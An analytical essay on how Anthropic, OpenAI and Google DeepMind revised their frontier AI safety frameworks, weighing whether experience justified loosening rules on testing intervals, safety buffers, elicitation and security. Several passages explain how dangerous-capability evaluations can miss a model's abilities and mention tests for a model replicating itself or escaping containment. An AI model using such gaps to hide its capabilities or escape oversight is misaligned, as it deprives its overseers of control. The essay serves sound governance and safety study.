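# Lessons from Implementation as a Reason for Loosening AI Safety Frameworks

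## What safety frameworks specify and what the argument from experience claims

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publicly states in advance which abilities would make one of its models dangerous, how it will test for them, and which protections it must have ready when a model acquires them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea.

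All three developers have since revised their frameworks, often on the grounds that working under the old rules had shown some of them to be too rigid, unworkable or written too early. Some of these revisions were loosenings, meaning that they let a developer do something the earlier text forbade or skip something it required. Calling a change a loosening describes the text and does not imply that the change was wrong, since a rule that protects nobody may deserve to be removed. The dispute is over whether experience supported the changes.

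The wording of frameworks matters more than it did in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that frameworks began as voluntary promises but that legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it; METR reproduces the clause. The developer still chooses most of the content, so amending the framework can change what it is legally required to do.

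### The parts of a framework

One commitment, in simplified form, is that if a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the developer must hold the model back until it has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The condition follows a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), and the requirement follows the policy's central promise, which covers training as well as release.

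The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To find them, Google DeepMind (2024) traced the main paths by which a model could cause harm and then identified the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. Each threshold is a written description of what a model can do or help people do, not a test score, so the developer still has to find tests that can stand in for it.

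Thorough testing takes time, so developers tie it to how much a model has grown since the last round. They measure growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A model trained with three times the computation of its predecessor, using algorithms that are twice as efficient, counts as a sixfold increase. OpenAI (2023) planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic settled on a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). These different thresholds suggest that each company made a judgement call.

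A model can cross a threshold unnoticed between two rounds of tests, so a warning test has to trigger early. The safety buffer is the margin between the point where the test triggers and the point where the developer expects the danger. If tests are run at every sixfold increase in computation, the warning must trigger while the model is still more than a sixfold increase away from the threshold. Setting the buffer correctly requires a forecast of how fast a particular ability grows with computation.

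A low score can also mislead, because the model may have an ability that the testers failed to bring out. Elicitation is the attempt to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Testers switch off its trained refusals, fine-tune it on the task, and give it tools and expert prompts. METR gives the example of a model trained to refuse harmful requests, whose users later discover a prompt that gets around the refusal. A weak test would have missed that the model already had the ability.

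Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who has them can remove every other safeguard. Others govern use by filtering questions and answers, monitoring activity, or limiting access to vetted customers. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered its models in 2024, and Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop misuse and to keep weights from thieves without state backing.

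Safety frameworks also set decision rules. OpenAI's first framework had the plainest. Staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical in every risk category. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it rated high or below. A Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Such rules sometimes take effect. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards.

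A framework can also put the burden of proof on the developer to show that a model is safe enough or far enough from a threshold, rather than wait for a test to signal danger. The developer does this through an affirmative case, which is a written argument supported by evidence. Anthropic's Risk Reports, required under its policy since February 2026, are periodic public assessments of the overall risk from its models.

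The last part is the procedure for amendment. In 2023, OpenAI required a team that wanted a change to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. This standard is demanding, but OpenAI promised only to show the case to its board and, with redactions, to staff. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose directors.

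Outsiders mostly learn of an amendment from a changelog, the developer's own list of what it changed. A redline shows every altered word, so the developer cannot choose which changes to disclose. Anthropic links redlines for version 2.2 and versions 3.1 to 3.4 of its policy but lists none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. It describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite.

### Prescriptive rules and outcome-based requirements

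A prescriptive rule specifies the exact test, number, interval or control. Magic, a company that builds coding models, has an unusually clear example in its policy. If a finished model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. Anyone who can run the benchmark on the model can check whether this requirement applies.

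An outcome-based requirement specifies a result but not how to achieve it. For example, if the requirement is to protect the model's weights against non-state attackers, the security team may choose its own controls and replace them as attackers change their methods.

Prescriptive rules become outdated. A benchmark that distinguishes strong models from weak ones one year may no longer do so the next, and staff who must still run it have less time for a better test. Magic reserved the right to raise its 50% figure. A company can also comply fully with such a rule while a danger arises in a way the rule doesn't cover.

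Outcome-based requirements are harder to check because someone has to judge whether the safeguards achieve the result. Unless outsiders get access, that person works for the developer. A missed test date is a visible breach, but weak protection against theft may go unnoticed until a theft occurs. Replacing a fixed control with a goal can therefore make a shortfall harder to detect, even if protection stays as strong as before or improves.

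### Documents written to be changed

None of the three developers presented its first framework as finished. OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) "a living document" and described the risk levels in it as speculative. Google DeepMind labelled its framework exploratory, expected it to "evolve substantially", and aimed to implement it by early 2025, so the company had no experience of applying the framework when it was published. Anthropic committed to regular updates in its first policy, according to GovAI.

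A developer does not break a promise merely by revising a safety framework it has called a "living document." But that label allows the framework to be tightened as well as loosened. A company that discovers its tests are unreliable could widen its safety buffer or drop the tests, and the label gives no reason to prefer either.

The main versions are these:

| Developer and framework | Version | Date |
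|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | 18 December 2023 |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 |
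| | 3.0 | current in December 2025 |

The Anthropic dates show when each version took effect. OpenAI was working on another rewrite in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Anthropic's reflections of May 2024

Anthropic gave the first public account of applying a safety framework in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), eight months after its policy took effect. Much of the account is favourable to having rules. The policy had helped managers settle priorities, timelines and headcount. Its security targets had been especially useful to the security team, and about 8% of all employees were by then working on security or closely related areas.

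The problem was measurement. Question-and-answer tests were quick to run but did not resemble real danger well. Trials that compared people using a model with people using a search engine gave better evidence, but they took a long time and needed enough participants and a sound expert baseline. To test tasks that a model carries out on its own, engineers had to build realistic and secure virtual environments, which was hard to do at scale. Experts could probe a model's abilities in a more open-ended way, but this was less rigorous and harder to reproduce.

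Anthropic found no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability from a model and training the model to have it. A rule that demands full elicitation therefore has no natural stopping point, and more staff would not remove this difficulty.

Anthropic concluded from this that "setting overly-specific requirements is unlikely to stand the test of time" where research questions remain open. It summarised its approach as five broad commitments: identify the dangerous capabilities, test for them, respond with ASL-3 safeguards or pause, extend the policy to the next level before proceeding, and check that the company does all this. For security, it proposed stating the goal and then requiring "attestation", meaning a detailed list of controls, a review by disinterested experts and approval by the board.

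Anthropic also argued for fixed rules, writing that test results specified in advance "help avoid production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards", even if the resulting thresholds are somewhat crude or arbitrary.

The post is uneven as evidence. It is specific about testing methods, which Anthropic's teams had used. But it does not identify any rule that led to a worse decision, and its only information on the burden of compliance is a staffing figure for security. Anthropic was still building the ASL-3 standard at the time, so the post's preference for goals over listed controls was partly a prediction about rules that were not yet in force.

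### The argument from experience

Anthropic has continued to argue in this way. It presented version 2.2 as an update for lessons learned over the previous year, and when it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that more than two years had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The developer wrote a rule.
2. It applied the rule.
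3. A problem appeared.
4. Therefore the rule should change.

Suppose a framework requires a trial with human participants before every release. The developer runs two ten-week trials, and both times the results arrive after the planned release date. The developer then deletes the requirement, citing its experience with the trials as the reason.

If a developer publishes only the word "burdensome", readers cannot check the third step. They cannot tell ten weeks from two, or a bad rule from a badly run trial. Publishing dates and a short description of what went wrong would settle much of this, and would rarely reveal anything sensitive.

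Even if the ten weeks are well documented, the fourth step does not follow, because a smaller change might fix the problem. The developer could start the trial earlier, hire more staff, or require the trial only for models that clearly outperform their predecessors. Safety rules also pose a particular difficulty, because a rule meant to hold back a release will feel like a problem exactly when it works. The delay counts against the rule only if the added safety was too small to justify it.

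Or the developer may never have run a trial, because no model had come close enough to the threshold to require one, in which case the second step is missing. The developer may still be right, and it has a decent reason not to wait, since a bad rule discovered during an emergency could do real damage. But its claim is then a prediction rather than a lesson from implementation, and it needs support, such as evidence from comparable trials or an estimate that outsiders can challenge.

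### Too prescriptive, impractical, premature

Developers and their defenders often run together three complaints about old rules, although each calls for different evidence and a different remedy.

A developer that calls a rule too prescriptive accepts the rule's purpose but objects to the method it requires. The developer should be able to name another method that serves the purpose at least as well. The natural remedy is to state the purpose in the framework and leave the choice of method open, as Anthropic proposed for security in 2024. If a revision removes the purpose along with the method, the complaint that the rule was too prescriptive does not justify the change.

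A rule is impractical if the developer cannot follow it, or can follow it only with an unreasonable amount of time, money or staff. The evidence for this is a record of attempts to follow the rule and what they required. The complaint can also apply to the rule's purpose, because sometimes no method within the developer's means will achieve it. Whether a rule is impractical also depends on the company's resources and on how much delay it will accept. For example, a developer that insists on a new model every two months will find a ten-week trial impractical, but could manage it by accepting a longer gap between models.

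A premature rule requires knowledge that nobody had when the developer wrote it. For example, a requirement to prove a precise safety buffer is premature if no one can yet forecast how a dangerous ability grows with computation. More money will not help much in the short run, and a different method may not exist. But this objection holds only until the knowledge is available, so a developer that removes a rule on this ground should be able to name the missing knowledge, replace the rule with a cruder temporary protection, and say what finding would lead it to restore the rule.

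## Anthropic, October 2024: fewer fixed rules for testing models

With version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic became the first of the three developers to cite a year of working under its own rules as a reason for a major revision. It had reviewed its compliance with version 1.0 and found four shortfalls. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic judged that they had posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track compliance. The announcement covered three of the shortfalls. Anthropic disclosed the fourth, which concerned the safety buffer, on a separate page of policy updates.

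Much of the new flexibility went into the rules for testing, although the revision also changed some thresholds and safeguard requirements.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Shortfall disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth trigger | Test after every fourfold increase in effective compute | Fourfold figure kept | None |
| Time trigger | Test every three months | Test after six months of accumulated improvements | One round finished three days late |
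| Safety buffer | Aim for sixfold | Make informal forecasts | Tests in one domain not designed to establish the buffer |
| Elicitation | Count abilities that extra work costing under 1% of training could bring out | Match the efforts of realistic attackers | Some tests lacked basic techniques |
| Choice of tests | Specify tests in the policy, which only the board can amend | Make an affirmative case to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Autonomy tasks changed without a policy update |

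### How the buffer and the test interval worked together

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also "aimed to set" the safety buffer at sixfold. The difference was meant to let training continue safely while the tests ran.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the warning test triggers at 100 units. In the worst case, the developer tests the model at 99 units and finds nothing. The next test is due after a fourfold increase, at 396 units, and it triggers. The model's effective compute can then grow by a factor of only 600/396, or about 1.5, before the model becomes dangerous. The worst-case margin is the buffer divided by the testing interval, or 6/4 = 1.5.

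That leaves little time. With constant hardware and methods, a training run that took 60 days to reach 400 units would reach 600 after another 30. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set about a month as the ideal time for finishing a full round of tests and deciding what to do, and this example allows no more than that.

The scheme fails if the buffer is smaller than the interval. With a threefold buffer, the warning test in the example would trigger at 200 units. A model that passed at 199 would not be due for another test until 796, well beyond the danger point.

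Version 2.0 kept the fourfold interval and dropped the sixfold buffer. In place of the buffer, Anthropic required informal forecasts of how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks at the next round of testing. The company said it would try to improve these forecasts until they could support risk judgements, which implies that they could not yet. The sixfold figure had let readers see that the buffer was larger than the interval. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether testing at every fourfold increase is frequent enough.

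Still, the old number may have given little protection. Anthropic said it dropped the number because the science of testing was too immature to predict the precise buffer with confidence. The fourth shortfall supports this, since in one unnamed domain the company had not explicitly designed its tests to establish a sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Even in version 1.0, the link between test scores and the buffer was loose. For autonomy tests, Anthropic implemented the buffer by setting the trigger at 50% of the tasks, with no calculation connecting that figure to a sixfold difference in compute.

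So the objection that this rule was premature is well supported. Anthropic named the missing knowledge and used a cruder estimate instead. It did not say what finding would lead it to restore a numerical buffer, only that quantitative predictions might become necessary. For the time being, it thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

Anthropic could have made a smaller change by testing more often, which gives some protection if nobody knows the size of the buffer. With tests at every doubling of effective compute, even a threefold buffer leaves a margin of 3/2 = 1.5. In version 1.0, Anthropic had mentioned testing at every doubling as a possibility for more dangerous models. Under version 2.0, if a model is just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer has discretion to limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until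 ASL-3 safeguards are ready.

The trigger remained fourfold, but other parts of it changed. Version 1.0 tracked effective compute through general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In version 2.0, Anthropic planned to use data relevant to the dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science, which is probably an improvement. But Anthropic also removed from the testing rules its explicit promise to test in the middle of a training run. It now said it planned to track effective compute during the main phase of training and might replace that measure with a similar one.

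### From three months to six

The time trigger covered improvements that are not reflected in the amount of computation used for training. After the main phase of training, developers can make a model more capable through fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Anthropic had no good measure of these gains, so it used elapsed time instead. Extending the interval from three months to six doubled the time these gains could build up without a full test.

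By Anthropic's own figures, the longer testing interval could let a model pass the danger point between two tests that were both on time. In an appendix to version 2.0, Anthropic informally estimated that such enhancements were worth a threefold increase in effective compute per year, or a factor of about 1.32 in three months and 1.73 in six. If effective compute from the main phase of training also grows by almost the full fourfold between tests, the combined growth is about 4 × 1.32 = 5.3 under the old schedule, which a sixfold buffer covers. Under the new schedule it is about 4 × 1.73 = 6.9, which exceeds the buffer.

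This is a worst case, and the threefold estimate may be too high. If the gains are below 2.25-fold a year, the six-month interval still fits within a sixfold buffer. Anthropic gave no such calculation in its changelog or on its updates page and did not explain why it chose six months rather than four or five.

Anthropic gave two reasons for a longer interval. On the updates page, it wrote that the most recent round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and that the delay had let the teams refine their elicitation and produce better tests. The new policy would therefore clarify how to measure the interval and extend it to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". In the changelog, Anthropic claimed more broadly that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

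The three-day overrun does little by itself to justify doubling the interval. Three days is about 3% of three months, and a week's grace would have covered it. A clearer definition of the interval might also have been enough. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman's October 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the old rule seemed to require each round of testing to finish within three months of the end of the last. This is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take. Counting to the start of the next round would solve the problem whether the interval is three months or six.

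The argument therefore depends on the claim about rushed testing, which is plausible. If a full round takes a month, a team on a three-month schedule spends a third of its time running tests, while a team on a six-month schedule spends a sixth and has more time left to improve them. Anthropic's May 2024 complaint that trials with human participants were slow is consistent with this claim.

But the only published evidence for the claim is the sentence in the changelog and the remark on the updates page. Anthropic did not say how many rounds of testing were affected, which tests the teams cut short, how many hours they spent, or how the results of hurried and unhurried tests compared. Only about four three-month intervals fit between September 2023 and October 2024, so a useful account could have been brief. The one concrete detail, that three extra days improved the tests, suggests that the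 teams were short of days or weeks rather than months.

The old rule, in version 1.0, also let Anthropic reduce the work by testing in stages, starting with something as simple as a multiple-choice test and running more demanding tests only if the model did well. The company did not explain why this had failed to relieve the pressure. Simple tests may be too unreliable to rule out danger, or models may already have been doing well enough on them to require the more demanding ones. Either explanation would have strengthened the case for six months.

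Stein-Perlman called the new interval weaker than the original but said six months seemed "fine for now". In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, he worried that once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, he would be uncomfortable with tests up to six months old. He would then prefer tests of the final model before release, though he acknowledged that these delay the release and so give the developer a reason to rush the tests.

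Stein-Perlman also objected to the word "routinely". Under version 2.0, Anthropic would routinely make a preliminary assessment of whether a full test was due, but on no set schedule. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision replied that the policy already meant a full test at least every six months. Stein-Perlman answered that if the company checked at 5.5 months, no full test would be due, and if it next checked at 7.5 months, the full test would start six weeks late without breaking the rule. He did not suspect Anthropic of planning this, but he wanted the wording to be clear enough for outsiders to tell what the company had committed to.

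### Elicitation without a fixed percentage

In version 1.0, Anthropic put the 1% figure in the definition of a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards. A model met the definition if it could do something dangerous immediately, or after additional work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that meant less than $1 million of additional work. In the 2024 changelog, Anthropic described this as a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation, and said that specific methods of this kind may become outdated as research advances.

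Version 2.0 requires Anthropic to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for a realistic attacker cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model. These researchers must use versions without safety training and, at a minimum, fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

There are good reasons to prefer this. A percentage of training cost has no fixed relation to what attackers can spend. For a model that costs $1 billion to train, 1% is $10 million, which many of the groups that ASL-3 safeguards are meant to stop could not afford. A cheap new prompting method may also bring out more of a model's capabilities than an expensive round of fine-tuning.

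However, the new requirement is weaker in one respect. Under version 1.0, testers had to use the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of. Under version 2.0, they have to match a realistic attacker, who may not know all of those techniques. Anthropic must decide which attackers are realistic and how much testing effort matches theirs, and readers have no figure to check that decision against.

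The shortfall that Anthropic disclosed is an argument for a more detailed rule rather than a more general one. Some of Anthropic's tests had left out chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which testers take several answers and keep the best one. Anthropic called these basic techniques, and a checklist that named them would have caught the omission. The minimum in version 2.0 names neither, although its reference to "expert prompting" would presumably cover chain-of-thought. Anthropic responded to the shortfall by starting to track such gaps systematically.

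Anthropic also wrote that it considered the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" low. Stein-Perlman did not believe this, and quoted Anthropic's earlier report on Claude 3, in which the testers expected they had substantially under-elicited the model's abilities and that better fine-tuning and prompting could improve its results considerably.

The Anthropic employee replied with a different claim, that under-elicitation had been significant but the model was far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across. Stein-Perlman had already accepted this, so the two agreed that the weak tests had probably not led to a wrong decision in 2024. This defence becomes less useful as models approach a threshold, and it relies on an estimate of the remaining distance. When Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, it had said it could not predict that distance with confidence.

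### From prespecified tests to an affirmative case

Version 1.0 described in detail one set of tests, which checked whether a model could begin to survive and copy itself without human help. It listed five tasks that Anthropic expected to take a human expert two to eight hours each. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service that stole customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a program that spread to poorly protected computers. The model got ten attempts at each task, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per attempt, and a single success counted as a pass. Passing at least three of the five tasks triggered the warning.

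Anthropic did not publish the equivalent tests for weapons, which were still in development. It described the five autonomy tasks as placeholders that would "almost certainly change substantially", but they were part of the policy, which only the board could amend.

In its last round of testing before the revision, Anthropic used autonomy tasks different from those listed in version 1.0 without first updating the policy. It attributed this shortfall to an ambiguity in version 1.0, which could be read as requiring an update. Anthropic believed the new tasks better tested work that takes an expert two to eight hours, but it included no comparison of the two sets in its account. Version 2.0 removes the ambiguity by no longer listing tasks.

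One participant in the *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* discussion gave an independent reason to think the five original tasks made a poor test. A model able to pass more than half of all tasks of this kind could easily pass only two of the five. A model exactly at the threshold, with a 50% chance of passing each task, would pass two or fewer half of the time, and the test would then miss it. Counting one success in ten attempts as a pass made the test more cautious and offset some of this weakness.

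The same discussion supports Anthropic's claim that the old text was ambiguous. Stein-Perlman had accused the company of treating the 50% mark as an early warning in its Claude 3 report, when version 1.0 made it the threshold itself. The Anthropic employee called this a difference in terminology. After another participant compared the passages, Stein-Perlman withdrew the criticism and apologised. That participant found no clear change of policy, but still thought Anthropic had either used a bad warning test or decided that the five tasks were unusually easy without saying so in its report.

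Under version 2.0, Anthropic must write a Capability Report that makes an affirmative case that the model is far enough from each threshold. The report must identify the most likely and most serious ways the model could cause harm, provide strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and explain the test results. If Anthropic cannot make this case, it must act as though the model has crossed the threshold. This is stricter than the old rule, which let a model proceed if no test triggered, even if the tests were bad. A bad test now leaves Anthropic without the evidence it needs to proceed.

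Version 2.0 loosened the rules on who decides and when. Under the old rules, Anthropic could design a new test if it concluded after a trigger that the existing one had been too cautious. But it had to pause training first, confirm that the model was not close to the next level of risk, and make a policy update with board approval before it resumed. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the case is good enough. If they decide to release the model, they share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but the board no longer approves changes to the tests.

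Anthropic explained that predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger well short of the real danger. It also said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The shortfall with the autonomy tasks is one example. Anthropic did not say how many other changes there had been or how long an approval took.

Anthropic could have kept more of the old protection against production pressure, which it had valued five months earlier. For instance, the board could have delegated the approval of new tests to a committee and required that the tests and pass marks be fixed before anyone saw the results. Version 2.0 contains a weaker form of this idea, in which Anthropic promised to publish its plans for current and future assessments and, "where possible", to describe the results that would show a model to be no longer safe under ASL-2.

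A member of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses developers' risk management, objected that the new policy lacked concrete details about the evaluations and that Anthropic was in effect asking people to trust it. In remarks quoted in the *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* discussion, he warned that Anthropic could change its criteria to suit itself as its models improved. He had expected the policy to become more specific with experience. One reply agreed that the new policy was vaguer but said the old one had been less precise than he suggested, because Anthropic had offered the five tasks only as examples.

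Stein-Perlman objected that the procedure amounted to little more than a decision by two executives, and he wanted strong third-party auditing. An Anthropic staff member replied that no organisation was then able to carry out such an audit, and that the company had committed to seeking feedback from outside experts and was funding new evaluators. Someone from METR partly disagreed, saying that METR could not promise thorough tests for every leading developer at short notice, but that developers' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity.

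Anthropic has not returned to prespecified tests. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company wrote that it still could not specify in great detail in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It acknowledged that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment and concluded that the best solution was probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

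## Anthropic, October 2024: changed triggers and safeguard requirements

Version 2.0 also changed which abilities trigger ASL-3 safeguards and what those safeguards are. The lessons Anthropic drew from its first year came from the shortfalls in testing, not from operating under ASL-3, which no model had yet required.

Anthropic therefore gave other reasons for most of the changes in this part of the policy. It said a new view of the threat justified its changes to the replication threshold and to protection against copying. It said it made the ASL-3 standard more general because of what it expected to learn later, and it presented lighter safeguards for trusted users as a clarification.

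### Replication becomes a checkpoint

Version 1.0 required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that passed at least half of the autonomy tasks, which tested for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic then had to pause training until it had ASL-3 security in place, and could not release the model without the other ASL-3 safeguards.

In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this level of ability into a checkpoint, which it defined as being able to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, without setting a pass mark. When a model reaches the checkpoint, the company must test it against a higher threshold for AI research and specify the safeguards for that threshold in more detail. The company only aims to have met the ASL-3 security standard by then, or to be close to it. Anthropic could therefore keep training and release, under ASL-2 safeguards, a model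 that the old rule would have stopped.

Anthropic said it had chosen the old trigger to "establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". It now believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not warrant ASL-3. This is a judgement about the danger, and Anthropic did not cite any problem it had encountered in applying the rule to support it.

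Version 1.0 partly supports the judgement. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model would probably be unable to persist in the real world, or to get past even simple security measures and steal its own weights, and provisionally assigned real-world replication to ASL-4. The numerical boundary was also hard to interpret. *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objected that passing 50% of the tasks was difficult to translate into a level of risk to society.

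But in version 1.0, Anthropic also wanted to protect such a model because, if someone stole it, later improvements in fine-tuning or tools might allow it to survive and spread. Anthropic considered this risk small, but said it was difficult to estimate how much such improvements would add. In version 2.0, it did not explain why this reason no longer applied. It attributed its choice of priorities to commissioned research, expert discussions and forecasts, but named none of the research reports. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* found the substantial change to the ASL-3 threshold unsettling and the explanation lacking.

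Anthropic could have kept requiring ASL-3 security at the checkpoint and dropped only the safeguards against misuse. This would have fitted the new policy, which separates the two and allows a threshold to require just one. It would also have covered version 1.0's remaining risk, which began with theft.

Version 2.0 has no threshold for replication itself, even at a higher level. Anthropic promised to update its list of thresholds by the time a model reached the checkpoint. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman noted that the old policy was about "containment", which covers both a model's escape and its theft, whereas the new one was only about security. He added that the old policy had not really addressed escape at ASL-3 either.

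### A narrower trigger for misuse

Anthropic also narrowed the other ASL-3 trigger. In version 1.0, this trigger covered any model that substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, whether by spreading dangerous abilities, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. Anthropic planned to test for risks from cyberattacks as well as from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

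The threshold in version 2.0 covers only help with those weapons for people with a basic technical background. Anthropic moved cyberattacks to a list of abilities that it would investigate without setting a threshold. Version 1.0 would have required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that enabled a criminal group to kill thousands of people by disabling hospital computers. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would have to assess the danger and consider restricting access, but no particular safeguards would follow automatically. The changelog does not mention moving cyberattacks to this list.

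Anthropic's stated reason in the policy was that evidence might later show ASL-3 to be unnecessary for such abilities, for instance because defenders could use them too. That is plausible, since a model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it. But the same uncertainty could justify requiring ASL-3 until there is such evidence. Anthropic took this more cautious approach to weapons, where the company bears the burden of proof.

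The weapons threshold became more precise. Anthropic would compare what attackers with funding and up to a year could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. Keeping the baseline at 2023 means that Anthropic would measure the combined effect of many small improvements, each of which might look harmless compared with the one before.

Anthropic also moved the deadline for defining the next level, ASL-4. In version 1.0, it promised to define ASL-4 abilities and warning tests before continuing to train a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. In version 2.0, it promised to check such a model against the "forthcoming" ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it. The changelog omits this change too.

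### From listed controls to a general standard

Anthropic described its new ASL-3 requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". To release a model, it must show that its safeguards are robust to persistent attempts at misuse. To protect the weights, it must show that they are highly protected against most attackers. The keeping of logs illustrates the difference:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
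|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days | Keep any logs necessary for monitoring and for fixing vulnerabilities |
| What a customer could check | The retention period in the contract | Whether the contract mentions logs |
| What an auditor could check | Whether a 29-day-old record still exists | Whether Anthropic has good reasons for the period it chose |
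| What would count as a breach | Deleting logs after a week | Keeping too little to detect or investigate misuse |

The old rule is much easier to check, but it guarantees little by itself, since a company could keep every log for 30 days and never read any of them. Under the new rule, the auditor has to judge whether the logs serve their purpose, which is a better test if the auditor has enough access to apply it.

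Anthropic predicted that the change would let it adapt its safeguards more flexibly as its understanding improved. After a year of preparing for ASL-3, the company might have found some of the listed controls wasteful or obsolete, but it did not name any. In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised to publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures once the research organisation RAND finished a report on securing model weights. Version 2.0 cites the finished report as guidance but does not include the fuller list.

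The new standard keeps some detail, including a list of categories of security measures and an estimate that security and closely related work would need roughly 5–10% of Anthropic's employees. In May 2024, the company had already put that share at about 8%, so the estimate required no increase.

Some of the required results changed too. Version 1.0 required that experts trying to misuse the model fail to obtain information that "significantly enables" catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected these attempts to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. Version 2.0 required that realistic attackers be highly unlikely to consistently obtain information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophe compared with other available tools. It did not specify a number of hours or a pass mark.

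The comparison with other tools could weaken the standard further. In version 1.0, Anthropic excluded rival companies' language models from its risk comparisons to avoid a "race to the bottom". The new red-teaming rule does not exclude them. If rival models count as available tools, another company's weak safeguards make it easier for Anthropic to meet the standard.

Version 1.0's security standard required that states be unable to steal the weights without significant expense. Version 2.0 exempts state programmes that specifically target Anthropic from this requirement, which Anthropic described in the changelog as a clarification. A complaint about prescriptive rules cannot justify this change, because it alters what the security must achieve and not only how. Anthropic's reason was that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to these attackers' ability to do harm.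 A state with its own weapons programme may gain little from a model that mainly helps beginners, but it could pass the stolen weights to others or lose them to another thief. In May 2025, Anthropic again narrowed the range of attackers covered, this time for insiders.

Version 2.0 also gave Anthropic more options if a model needs ASL-3 safeguards before they are ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures, such as storing the weights on an isolated network, if these give the same level of assurance. If no interim measure is adequate, Anthropic must withdraw the model from use or, where security is the problem, delete its weights. It must also pause training of any equally capable or stronger model until ASL-3 security is in place. These requirements are strict, but the two executives who decide whether to release the model also decide whether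 an interim measure is adequate to avoid them.

### Distillation attacks and the ASL-2 standard

In a distillation attack, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. This lets the attacker copy some of the first model's abilities without stealing its weights. Version 1.0's ASL-2 security standard called for monitoring of such large-scale abuse, and Anthropic removed this commitment in version 2.0.

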